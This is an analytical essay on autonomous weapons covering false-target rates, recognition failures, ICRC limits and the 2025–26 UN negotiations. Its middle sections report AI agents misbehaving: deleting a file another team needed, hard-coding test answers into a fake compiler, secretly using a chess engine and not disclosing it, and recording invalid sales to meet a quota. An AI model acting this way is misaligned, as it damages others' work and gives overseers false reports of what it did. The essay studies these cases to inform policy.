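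The most important number in the model is the false target attack rate, α, which is the density of objects that could fool the weapon multiplied by the chance that any one of them does. For a single square kilometre, α is mq, which is 0.099 in the large area above and 0.011 in the small box. The chance of searching an area A without attacking a false target is e^(−αA), which is about one in 20,000 for the large area and about 90 percent for the small box.

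When there are many valid targets, Jacques's formula for the chance of finding one begins with the same fraction as the lawful share above, but with densities instead of counts. False attacks damage the mission more when there is only one target. In a simulation of two munitions that followed the same path, the chance of success fell from 0.72 to 0.20 as the false attack rate rose from 0.005 to 0.05 per square kilometre. The large area in the example has twice that rate.

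This is somewhat reassuring, because it gives commanders a selfish reason to care about mistakes. A munition used on a bus can't be used on a tank. But this reason weakens as munitions get cheaper and commanders can afford to waste more of them. Kish (2005), in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, examined how results change with both the number of warheads and the limit on false attacks, so that decision makers could see the effect of each.

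Jacques also gives a reason to doubt that errors are independent. Suppose a munition has a 5 percent chance of mistaking an object for a target for 60 percent of the civilian objects in an area, a 10 percent chance for another 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance for the remaining 30 percent. The average mistake rate is 10 percent. But if one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, that object is more likely to be a confusing one, and a second munition has a 14.5 percent chance of making the same mistake.

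Checking a target with a second munition therefore helps less than it seems to. If the errors were independent, both munitions would be wrong about a civilian object 1 percent of the time, but in this example both are wrong 1.45 percent of the time. The rate would probably be even higher for two munitions that run the same software and approach from the same direction.

Designers also usually can't raise p without raising q. A recognition system has a threshold for how closely an object must resemble a target, and lowering it makes the system accept more real targets and more false ones. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, calculated the best fixed threshold for a single-use munition that searches for one target among an average of 25 objects that could fool it. At that threshold, the munition recognises 72 percent of real targets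 and, by Rosario's formula, mistakes about 2.5 percent of false ones for real ones. It attacks the target in 53.5 percent of missions and something else in 31.8 percent.

Rosario then capped false attacks at 20 percent of missions. The cap reduced false attacks by more than a third and successful attacks by about a tenth, to 48.3 percent. Many commanders would accept that trade, but someone has to impose the cap. Without it, the calculation counts a false attack only as a wasted munition, whether the munition hit a decoy or a hospital.

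Anyone using these models also needs values for their parameters. Kish, Jacques and Pachter write in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* that all the relevant values can come from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (its forces and how it organises them). Those sources might give good values for n and p, and might even list decoys. They are unlikely to cover civilian vehicles such as bread vans, although the number of civilian vehicles made most of the difference between the large box and the small one.

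### Recognition in unfamiliar places

The mistake rate is also hard to know in advance, because a weapon may have to work in conditions its testers never tried. Jacques points out that a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will attack far fewer false targets than one looking for a command van around a highway intersection. This is mainly because the desert has fewer objects that could be mistaken for the target, but the surroundings can also affect how well the weapon recognizes each object.

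Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. The network identified 96.8 percent correctly in the two landscapes it had trained on, sandstone and bare soil, but 22.8 percent in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

Part of the explanation is that the network had learned to recognise the ground. In another test, Shaya trained a network on images of ten military vehicles with the vehicles blacked out. From the thin frame of ground remaining, it identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground helped only in familiar places; in the new scenes, hiding the background raised the network's accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent.

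Gaps in the training images caused confident mistakes. The training set included images from a steep viewing angle for some vehicles but not for others. When the network was tested on the others from that angle, it identified them correctly 9 percent of the time, and 89.5 percent of the time it named one of the vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. It had no option to label a vehicle as unknown. A weapon built like this might classify a local make of bread van that its designers had never photographed as the closest match in its library, which could be an army lorry.

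These percentages are a good reason not to assume that a 1 percent mistake rate measured in one place will hold in another. They aren't values for q, because the network had to tell one civilian vehicle from another, which is probably harder than telling a tank from a car. If q rose from 1 to 5 percent, the weapon would make 49.5 wrongful strikes in the large area instead of 9.9. A larger area is also more likely to include a type of landscape that the weapon wasn't trained on, so enlarging the area can increase q as well as m.

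Some systems handle unfamiliar images better. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a test on 311 unfamiliar roadside images from a sensor-equipped bicycle. For three of the four main vehicle types, the system kept an F1 score of at least 0.90, where 1 means no false or missed identifications. Its score for minivans dropped from 0.91 to 0.72, mostly because it gave no classification in 25 percent of cases, up from 2.4 percent.

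A weapon that failed in that way would miss more lawful targets but would not attack more civilians, so p would fall and q would stay about the same. Designers therefore have some control over which error a weapon makes in an unfamiliar scene. But enemy drivers will often try to fool the camera, unlike the drivers in the bicycle test.

More testing would help, but rare mistakes are difficult to test for. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake per 8,100 civilian vehicles, testers would have to show it about 24,000 of them without an error. Even then, the result would apply only to places and vehicles like the ones in the test.

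### When the average looks acceptable

Even a weapon with a mistake rate q of zero could carry out unlawful strikes, because q covers only what the weapon aims at. Suppose it destroys ten enemy lorries, all of them lawful targets. Nine are on empty roads, but the tenth is next to a full bus, and striking it kills 20 civilians.

The average is two civilian deaths per strike. If the commander considers up to three deaths acceptable for destroying one of these lorries, the average is within that limit, but the tenth strike, which killed 20 people, far exceeds it. Judging each strike separately would have saved all 20 and let one lorry escape.

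At activation, however, the average may be the best estimate available. A commander may know from experience that about one lorry in ten stops near a crowd, but not which one. Each strike then has an expected cost of two deaths, and the commander can honestly conclude that each is proportionate. The estimate changes once somebody can see the bus, and a crew that saw it would have to call off the attack. A weapon that looks only for lorries would still be acting on the estimate from before the bus arrived. (If the law let the commander count all ten strikes as one attack, which is part of the dispute about the attack "as a whole", the total might pass even after the bus came into view.)

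Averages can mislead in tests of AI systems for the same reason. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) scores language models partly by the average number of strikes they order on purely civilian targets per simulated conflict, over 30 simulations. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but an average of one could mean one such strike in every simulation or 30 in one. A strike on a crowded hospital also counts the same as a strike on an empty one.

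A smaller box doesn't solve this problem and can hide it. The 10-square-kilometre box contains only 11 civilian vehicles, which keeps the count of wrongful strikes low. But if the nine military vehicles are parked along a village street, every lawful strike could kill people in the houses.

### Four errors in one order

An order to engage vehicles inside a square until noon can go wrong in at least four ways. AI researchers and economists have studied similar problems in other settings.

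| Error | Example in the square | Effect on the strikes | Related idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor proxy | A bread van counts as a target because of where it is | q is high | Misspecified objectives |
| Missing variable | The order doesn't mention the bus beside the tank | Lawful targets, excessive harm | Side effects |
| Expired condition | The army has returned a requisitioned lorry to its owner | n falls and m rises | Incomplete contracts |
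| Pressure to maximise a count | Superiors reward a unit for the number of vehicles it destroys | p and q both rise | Goodhart's law, specification gaming |

Adding a target profile to an area rule improves the proxy by lowering q, but it doesn't add any of the missing variables, such as who is standing nearby or what destroying the target would achieve.

AI researchers use the term "side effect" for damage to something that a system's objective didn't mention. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an AI agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This freed up space, but a sensible colleague would have checked whether anyone needed the file.

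Harm of this sort may be more common than deliberate cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model labelled 17.2 percent of them as destructive actions and 6.0 percent as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its users wanted. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a faked result, so the real ratio could be quite different.

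A condition that expires is a familiar problem in contracts. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, but people usually manage anyway. For example, a builder who finds a gas pipe where the plans show bare soil stops digging and phones the client. If they can't agree, a court can decide what the contract should have required.

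Military orders are incomplete too, but crews can often radio for new ones. That doesn't always help, though, as the air controller at Nasiriyah asked twice and got the same outdated answer both times. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact can't get new orders at all, so whoever writes its instructions has to anticipate changes such as the lorry going back to its owner at half past eleven, or at least specify when the weapon must stop.

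Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure can stop being reliable once people make it their target. The body count in Vietnam, which ambitious officers had reason to inflate, is an example. The same problem can arise in a weapon's software. Rosario found that if a munition is near the end of its flight and hasn't attacked anything, its best strategy is to lower its threshold for attacking, because an unused munition adds nothing to the score. It might then attack a bus that it would have ignored earlier. The tighter Rosario's cap on false attacks, the less the threshold changes during the flight.

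An area order is flawed from the moment an officer writes it, because it uses a poor proxy, omits relevant variables and depends on conditions that may expire. The pressure to maximise a count comes separately, from whoever decides how to score the results. An area definition can fail without that pressure, but the pressure makes the failure worse, as it did in the free-fire zones.

### Passing the tests

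*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between satisfying a written test and achieving its purpose, using AI agents on 30 programming tasks that range from a small data reader to a complete operating system. Each agent received a written specification and a set of tests that checked the required features one at a time. A second set of tests, hidden from the agents, used the same features in combination, as a real user would. The hidden tests added no requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

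The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often failed many of the hidden ones. In one case, an agent built a database program that passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The program could join two tables and group results, but it couldn't group the results of a join, because the agent had written each feature separately. The agent had worked towards the tests it could see, and those tests left out something that mattered. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate cheating.

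Another agent did cheat when it was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the fake because its visible score was higher.

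The gap between visible and hidden results also tended to grow with task size. For results near the worst end, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length only weakly predicted the gap for any particular task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. Something similar probably happens when a commander enlarges an area. The order is as short as before, but it now has to cover markets, hospitals and bus routes that weren't in the original area.

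These agents used models from early 2026, and some newer models rarely cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, reports that agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Less cheating wouldn't necessarily fix the database program, whose author hadn't cheated.

### An obedient weapon

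The comparison with AI agents fails in one important respect, because a weapon that follows a bad area rule hasn't exploited a loophole. The compiler agent could have done its task properly but produced a fake instead. A weapon instructed to strike every vehicle in the square can comply only by striking them all, including the van.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but the model's developers or users didn't intend it. In one of the paper's tests, a model short of its sales quota can reach it by recording invalid sales, such as one that belongs to a colleague. This resembles a unit that reports a dead farmer as a guerrilla. In both cases, whoever makes the entry knows, or could easily find out, that it is false, and makes it because the total matters.

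Whether the strike on the van meets their definition depends on what the officer meant by the square. If the officer presumed that everyone inside was hostile, the strike was intended, so it isn't gaming. If the square was only a limit, the strike was unintended but still complied with the written order, so it might technically qualify. But calling it gaming would suggest the wrong fix. Developers can respond to gaming by training a system to follow its instructions more faithfully, but here that would make the weapon hit the van more reliably, so the officer has to change the order instead.

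In some cases in between, it isn't clear whether the instructions or the system is at fault. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program to show its own ability. In all 20 attempts it secretly used a chess engine, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang thought the wording was partly to blame, since an AI trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. After Hoang added a definition that told the model to rely on its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts and lost.

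One added definition apparently changed the model's behaviour completely, although five attempts is a small sample and the model's failure to mention the engine is still a bad sign. This is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for AI systems, but it worked because the model could understand and apply the definition. An officer who changes an order from "vehicles" to "military vehicles" will get better results from a weapon with a good camera and suitable software, but not from a mine that measures only weight.

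## Would limits on area, duration and target type be enough?

Limits on area, duration and target type would prevent many wrongful strikes by autonomous weapons, but a limit on area does little by itself because it doesn't specify what the weapon may hit there. The ICRC has proposed detailed limits. Governments discussed similar limits at the United Nations for three years, and in November 2026 they left open whether any would be legally binding.

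### From activation to limits

Suppose an officer sends a drone over a valley at six in the morning to hunt for enemy tanks until ten. The ICRC's argument about such a weapon has five steps:

1. The officer doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where.
2. The law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't hand that judgement to a machine.
3. The drone needs no further human action once it is active, so the officer must make the judgement before activating it.
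4. The judgement must therefore cover every strike that could follow, anywhere in the valley, at any time until ten.
5. Nobody can judge so many possible strikes without narrowing them down first, so governments should limit what the weapon may attack, and where, when and how often.

The argument also depends on what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each person or object the weapon engages as a separate attack, but holds that they all begin at activation. It points to the 1996 mine protocol, which applies several of the rules on attacks when a soldier lays a mine, not when somebody steps on it. On this view, an officer can't excuse a terrible strike by averaging it with good ones from the same activation.

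The ICRC asks users to account only for relevant changes that they could reasonably foresee. A duty to vouch for every possible strike would, if taken literally, rule out most weapons, since a child can always run into the road while a shell is in the air. Even under the ICRC's standard, the drone's user must account for more than a gunner does, because far more can change in four hours than during a shell's flight.

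Each of the ICRC's proposed limits makes the officer's judgement easier in a different way.

| Proposed limit | How it helps the officer |
|---|---|
| Geographical scope | Fewer places to assess |
| Duration | Less time for people to arrive or for objects to change use |
| Scale | Fewer strikes to answer for |
| Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Little civilian harm to weigh |
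| Only military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships | Targets whose legal status rarely changes |
| No targeting of people | No need to predict who will surrender or be wounded |
| Supervision and a way to switch the weapon off | A chance to correct a judgement that has gone out of date |

The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". The ban would cover weapons that keep learning after activation, and probably some complex swarms, because their drones can interact in ways nobody planned.

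### What happened to the limits at the UN

Governments have discussed these limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the 1980 and 1996 rules on mines. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group worked by consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block the text.

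The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text*, from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), contained two clauses on area. Under the first, states should limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Under the second, they should keep each weapon within a "defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects". Neither clause set a maximum size or duration, and both were recommendations rather than requirements.

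"Military objects" isn't the usual legal term, and it could mean either anything an army is using, including a requisitioned lorry, or only things built for war. The ICRC took the clause to mean military objectives by nature. By July 2026 the chair had removed that restriction from the draft.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC objected that removing the restriction, and leaving out any ban on targeting people, would "significantly undermine" the text. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the strike. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between the weapon's activation and the strike.

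The ICRC proposed restoring the restriction and banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase the Mine Ban Treaty uses to describe anti-personnel mines. It was also worried about uses outside war, since police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons. Even so, it supported the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

The group adopted its final report by consensus, with an official date of 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock that Friday afternoon, and the session ended in the early hours of 5 September.

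Delegates removed a good deal from the draft in the last week. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the published report with the June draft. The summary below draws on that comparison and on Human Rights Watch's account.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Use only against military objects | Gone by July 2026 |
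| Limit on the number of engagements | Removed |
| Ban on use if effects can't be anticipated and limited | Removed |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the weapon itself | Removed |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law | Removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Human judgement and control | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |

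The final report contains a definition of autonomous weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply with it. It also has measures on control and human judgement, legal reviews, responsibility, and risk reduction.

Accounts of the report are less clear about the limits on area, duration and target types. Human Rights Watch doesn't list them among the losses. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates on 3 September that one proposed measure essentially followed the wording of the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the 2023 report already called for limits on target types, duration and scope. So some version of these limits probably survived, but without the cap on engagements.

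The definition complicates any limit because it covers a "combination" of weapons and other components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the part that finds a target and the part that strikes it may change from one attack to the next (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). An officer who has to keep such a system inside a perimeter may not know in advance which components belong to the system.

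### The dispute over foreseeing effects

The removed ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects was similar to the fourth step of the ICRC's argument. According to 한겨레21, Israel's delegation objected that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, using the information available before an attack. The delegation said the law doesn't require anyone to foresee the effects of the weapon itself, and that unexpected things often happen in battle.

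Israel is right that the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect. But an officer can't estimate the harm from an autonomous drone's strikes without some idea of what it will strike, so foreseeing the weapon's effects is a large part of the estimate.

The United States objected that the clause repeated another one, under which states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing obligations. If both were right that the clause only restated the law, deleting it did not change the law. But the deletion left the officer with less guidance on when not to activate a weapon.

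Delegates had a similar argument about whether states should have to ensure that these weapons are predictable. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability, but that a weapon still had to be predictable. The final report doesn't mention predictability.

States disputed even the word order of "human judgement and control". Portugal and Pakistan were among those that wanted to keep that order, because "control and human judgment" could allow a machine to exercise the control.

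### Who wants a treaty?

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. In the week after the experts finished, its delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that such weapons could greatly reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. His remarks are in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

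Türkiye accepted the report, but its delegate said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, according to a United Nations transcript from 4 September. She said control and human judgement didn't mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She also wanted to protect legitimate research and industry, and said nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Türkiye produces armed drones such as the Kargu-2, so it has a practical interest in these issues.

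The United States has been less explicit about its reasons, apart from objecting to duplication, but Human Rights Watch names it and Russia among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final wording on human judgement is closer to the Pentagon's directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not human control.

Support for a treaty still grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 that could vote because they were members of the convention. Halfway through the November conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

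Austria gave the main reasons in the week after the experts finished. Armies are adopting the technology quickly, and the rules may come to mean different things in different countries if each government interprets the law for itself. Austria also doubted that more discussion would settle anything unless it aimed at a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, bases its case on responsibility. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be held meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon, which requires them to understand how it functions. This fits the ICRC's reasoning about activation. An officer who can't tell what a drone will do can't judge its strikes in advance, and would be hard to blame for a particular strike afterwards.

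The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed wording weakened over the week. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

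The experts will therefore keep drafting until 2028. Whether the rules become legally binding now depends on their recommendation, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Since the experts too work by consensus, any one state can stop them from recommending a treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.

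### Testing the limits on past cases

We can imagine autonomous weapons, under the ICRC's limits, carrying out some of the instructions that soldiers, drone operators and missile crews followed in earlier wars.

| Instruction | Defined perimeter? | Limits that would have ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| Kherson: strike any moving vehicle in the red zone | Yes | Civilians absent; objectives by nature |
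| Gaza border strip: shoot any man who enters | Yes, but unmarked | Civilians absent; no targeting people |
| Nasiriyah: attack anything north of the canal | On one side only | Civilians absent; objectives by nature; no targeting people |
| Iraq, 2003: Patriot fires at missiles in a guarded sector | Yes | None |

The perimeter helps very little in these cases. The Kherson map defined an area precisely enough for a drone to stay within, but that didn't make any car inside it a lawful target. A perimeter does limit the number of errors, because a weapon that stays inside it can't hit anything outside.

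A cap on engagements does this more directly. A drone limited to two strikes can make at most two wrongful ones, however many buses it encounters. The cap doesn't make the drone better at choosing targets, so both strikes may still be wrong. But its removal is a real loss, because it was the only limit in the December draft that would have worked without anyone knowing how many civilians were in the area.

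A limit on area could even favour the more dangerous use. Suppose a weapon mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vehicles it meets for tanks. In 500 square kilometres of desert containing five civilian vehicles, it would make 0.05 wrongful strikes on average. In one square kilometre of city containing 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would make 20. A treaty that limited autonomous weapons to ten square kilometres would allow the city mission and forbid the desert one.

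It would be better to limit how many civilians and civilian objects the weapon is likely to encounter. The ICRC's rule that there should be none does more than the other limits to prevent civilian deaths. But it depends on somebody knowing that an area is empty, and commanders have often been wrong about this. About half of Antonivka's residents stayed through months of drone attacks and warnings. If a government could satisfy the rule by declaring that everyone had left, the treaty would contain the same presumption as the free-fire zones.

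So "absent" has to mean actually not there, and somebody has to check shortly before activation. The time limit should then depend on how quickly people could arrive, so an hour might be safe in a roadless marsh but far too long beside a motorway. A family walking from a village ten kilometres away needs about two hours to reach the boundary, but a car may need only ten minutes.

### Targets by nature

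Restricting weapons to military objectives by nature helps with a different problem by excluding things that are lawful targets only some of the time. It would also exclude land that is a target because of its location, such as a mountain pass. This is a minor loss, since the pass doesn't move, so a commander can attack it with an ordinary shell aimed at its coordinates.

The exclusion would be very useful in one situation, where an officer programs a drone to strike every vehicle on a road. Without it, the officer could claim that the road is the target and the drone is only keeping it closed. The exclusion would require the officer to set a profile for military vehicles, and the drone should then leave a bread van alone.

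Whether it does leave the van alone depends on its sensors. The restriction applies to what the user means to attack, but the weapon strikes whatever matches its profile. The Patriot batteries in 2003 had fixed sectors, human supervision and profiles for missiles, which are military objectives by nature, yet they shot down two allied jets. (The ICRC designed its limits to protect people under the law of war, not to prevent friendly fire, but a profile that mistakes a jet for a missile might also do so with an airliner.)

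Even a tank can stop being a lawful target. Its crew may be surrendering, or it may have broken down and been abandoned, so that destroying it would achieve nothing. Restricting the target type makes such cases less common but doesn't eliminate them. It also doesn't control who is standing beside the tank, so the officer has to rely on the rule about civilians for that.

The ban on targeting people would cover a gun that fires at human figures but not a weapon that strikes lorries, even though that weapon also kills their drivers. The driver of a lorry mistaken for a valid target is protected only if the limits on attacking vehicles work.

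### Would the limits forbid useful weapons?

A government opposing these limits can fairly point out that they would rule out some lawful attacks. A lorry full of ammunition is a lawful target whoever built it, and so is a ferry carrying an invading battalion. A drone that could recognise the ammunition might also do less harm than the alternatives. It could fly low because nobody is aboard, take a second look and wait until the road was clear. If a treaty forbade that drone, the commander might shell the road instead and kill more civilians. This would be a reason to take Russia's claim about reducing harm seriously, although Russia's delegate gave no example in his statement.

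The limits might also give armies a reason to hide among civilians. If autonomous weapons could strike only military vehicles, an army could move its soldiers in buses. The people and weapons still allowed to attack buses would then be more likely to identify any bus as a military target. Armies already use such tactics to some extent, as Serb forces reportedly did in Kosovo.

The ICRC acknowledges that some of its proposed limits would go beyond existing law. Governments have accepted such rules before. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids anti-personnel mines, even one that is fenced off and never hurts a civilian. Governments also banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely.

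The limits cover only weapons that choose their own targets, so they forbid less than they may seem to. The ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous just because it locks on to a target that someone has already chosen. The UN experts' definition makes a similar exception for a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that this means a group the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the weapon selects.

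The limits would still allow an operator who watches a battalion board a ferry to send a homing drone after that ferry, but they would forbid an order to find and sink ferries.

That reply holds as long as somebody can see the target and communicate with the drone. A jammed drone can't receive a new choice of target, so the commander would have to leave some lawful targets unattacked. Often there will be another chance to attack them, but a country facing an invasion may not get one, so governments with dangerous neighbours understandably hesitate.

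The limits would hinder armed forces little against missiles, radars and warships, which autonomous weapons could still attack and are mostly used against already. They would hinder them most against civilian vehicles and ships that an army has borrowed. The drones would have to spare any ferry that nobody had picked out before the jamming began, whether it carried soldiers or families.

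## How else could an autonomous weapon's objective be written?

An officer can make an area order much safer by adding conditions, but each condition helps only if the weapon can tell whether it is met. For example, a drone that chooses its own targets might be given the order "engage vehicles in box K from 06:00 to 12:00". An officer might rewrite this order in five stages.

| Stage | Words added | Error removed | Error that remains |
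|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the target | "Engage only enemy tanks and troop carriers" | Bread vans no longer meet the definition | The drone may mistake a van for a troop carrier |
| 2. Make the area an outer limit | "Being in box K does not make a vehicle hostile" | Location no longer tips the balance in doubtful cases | A real tank may have a bus beside it |
| 3. State what must stay true | "Engage only while the box has no civilian traffic" | Strikes on tanks in known traffic | Traffic may arrive after the last check |
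| 4. Add expiry and abort conditions | "Stop 20 minutes after the last survey, or after two strikes. Break off if a civilian vehicle appears or a crew climbs out" | Strikes based on old information | Changes that the drone doesn't notice |
| 5. Return doubts to a human | "If you can't confirm all this, hold fire and ask. If nobody answers, come home" | Strikes based on guesses | Confident mistakes |

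The first stage has a cost, because the drone must now ignore a requisitioned lorry full of soldiers.

The second stage matters when the drone is unsure what it has found, even though a tank in box K is a target either way. Recognition software can combine what the camera picks up with an assumption about how common targets are. With the same 90 percent recognition rate and 1 percent mistake rate as in the earlier example, a match is only 48 percent likely to be right if one vehicle in a hundred is military. If engineers set the software to assume that half are, it will rate the same match 99 percent likely to be right. An officer who thinks everyone in the box is hostile could therefore bring back the old presumption through that number without changing the order. The number should come from a recent count of what is in the box.

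Expiry matters because the third stage's condition goes out of date quickly. If the box is empty at 06:00 and civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every two hours on average, the chance that none has arrived is 85 percent after 20 minutes and 5 percent after six hours.

### A check before each strike

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a prototype that covers much of the first three stages. Their "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of an armed robot that proposes a strike and the part that fires. It works in four steps:

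1. It turns sensor data and maps into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions, and blocks the strike if any of them applies.
3. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the strike, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and blocks the strike if there is none.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm, and blocks the strike if even that harm is too great for the target's importance.

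The kill zone is an outer limit here, because one prohibition rules out strikes beyond it but being inside it never justifies a strike. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds that staff must set the kill boxes and the classes of target before the mission, and that the robot must confirm each target again before firing. The operator must tick every rule that could require the robot to fire, and then type their name to accept responsibility.

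The group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, based on a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb a Taliban funeral, the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the strike because cemeteries were on its list of cultural landmarks. That prohibition is also a crude rule about location, but it errs by blocking strikes on valid targets. It also depends on the map, so it doesn't protect a clinic that nobody has marked.

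In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It then found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

The team had rated the convoy's importance at two out of five. A table of invented values permitted low collateral damage at level two and none at level one, so a rating of one would have saved the taxi. The software did the comparison, but a person had already made the important judgement when setting the rating. If the enemy's offensive had collapsed that morning, the convoy would have mattered less, but its rating would still have been two.

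These demonstrations used made-up blast radii and a drone that could already tell soldiers from civilians with a known degree of certainty. Arkin and his colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and accept that their constraints may not capture everything needed on a battlefield.

### Orders for a weapon out of contact

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before releasing a weapon that will be out of contact for long periods or will act too fast for anyone to follow. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

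The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can work in, the missions it may carry out and their parameters, and who is responsible for what. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk. Commanders would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that a person could think about each decision. The conditions in the third and fourth stages would fit well in the directive, and an investigator could read it afterwards.

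Devitt admits there is a lot of evidence that advance care directives, the medical version, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind.

But a doctor with an outdated directive can see that the patient's condition isn't the one they discussed, and can ask the family. A drone can do the same only if someone has given it a way to test whether its directive is out of date. Devitt proposes a procedure but reports no trial of it, and leaves the specific legal limits to whoever writes each directive.

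### From a commander's words to machine rules

Someone also has to translate orders into conditions that software can check, and some recent projects use language models for part of this work. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. When a command arrives, the software finds the three rules of engagement that most resemble it and passes them to a language model, along with the robots' positions. The model proposes actions, then checks them under different instructions. One rule, which is close to the fifth stage, makes monitoring the default when the commander's intent is ambiguous.

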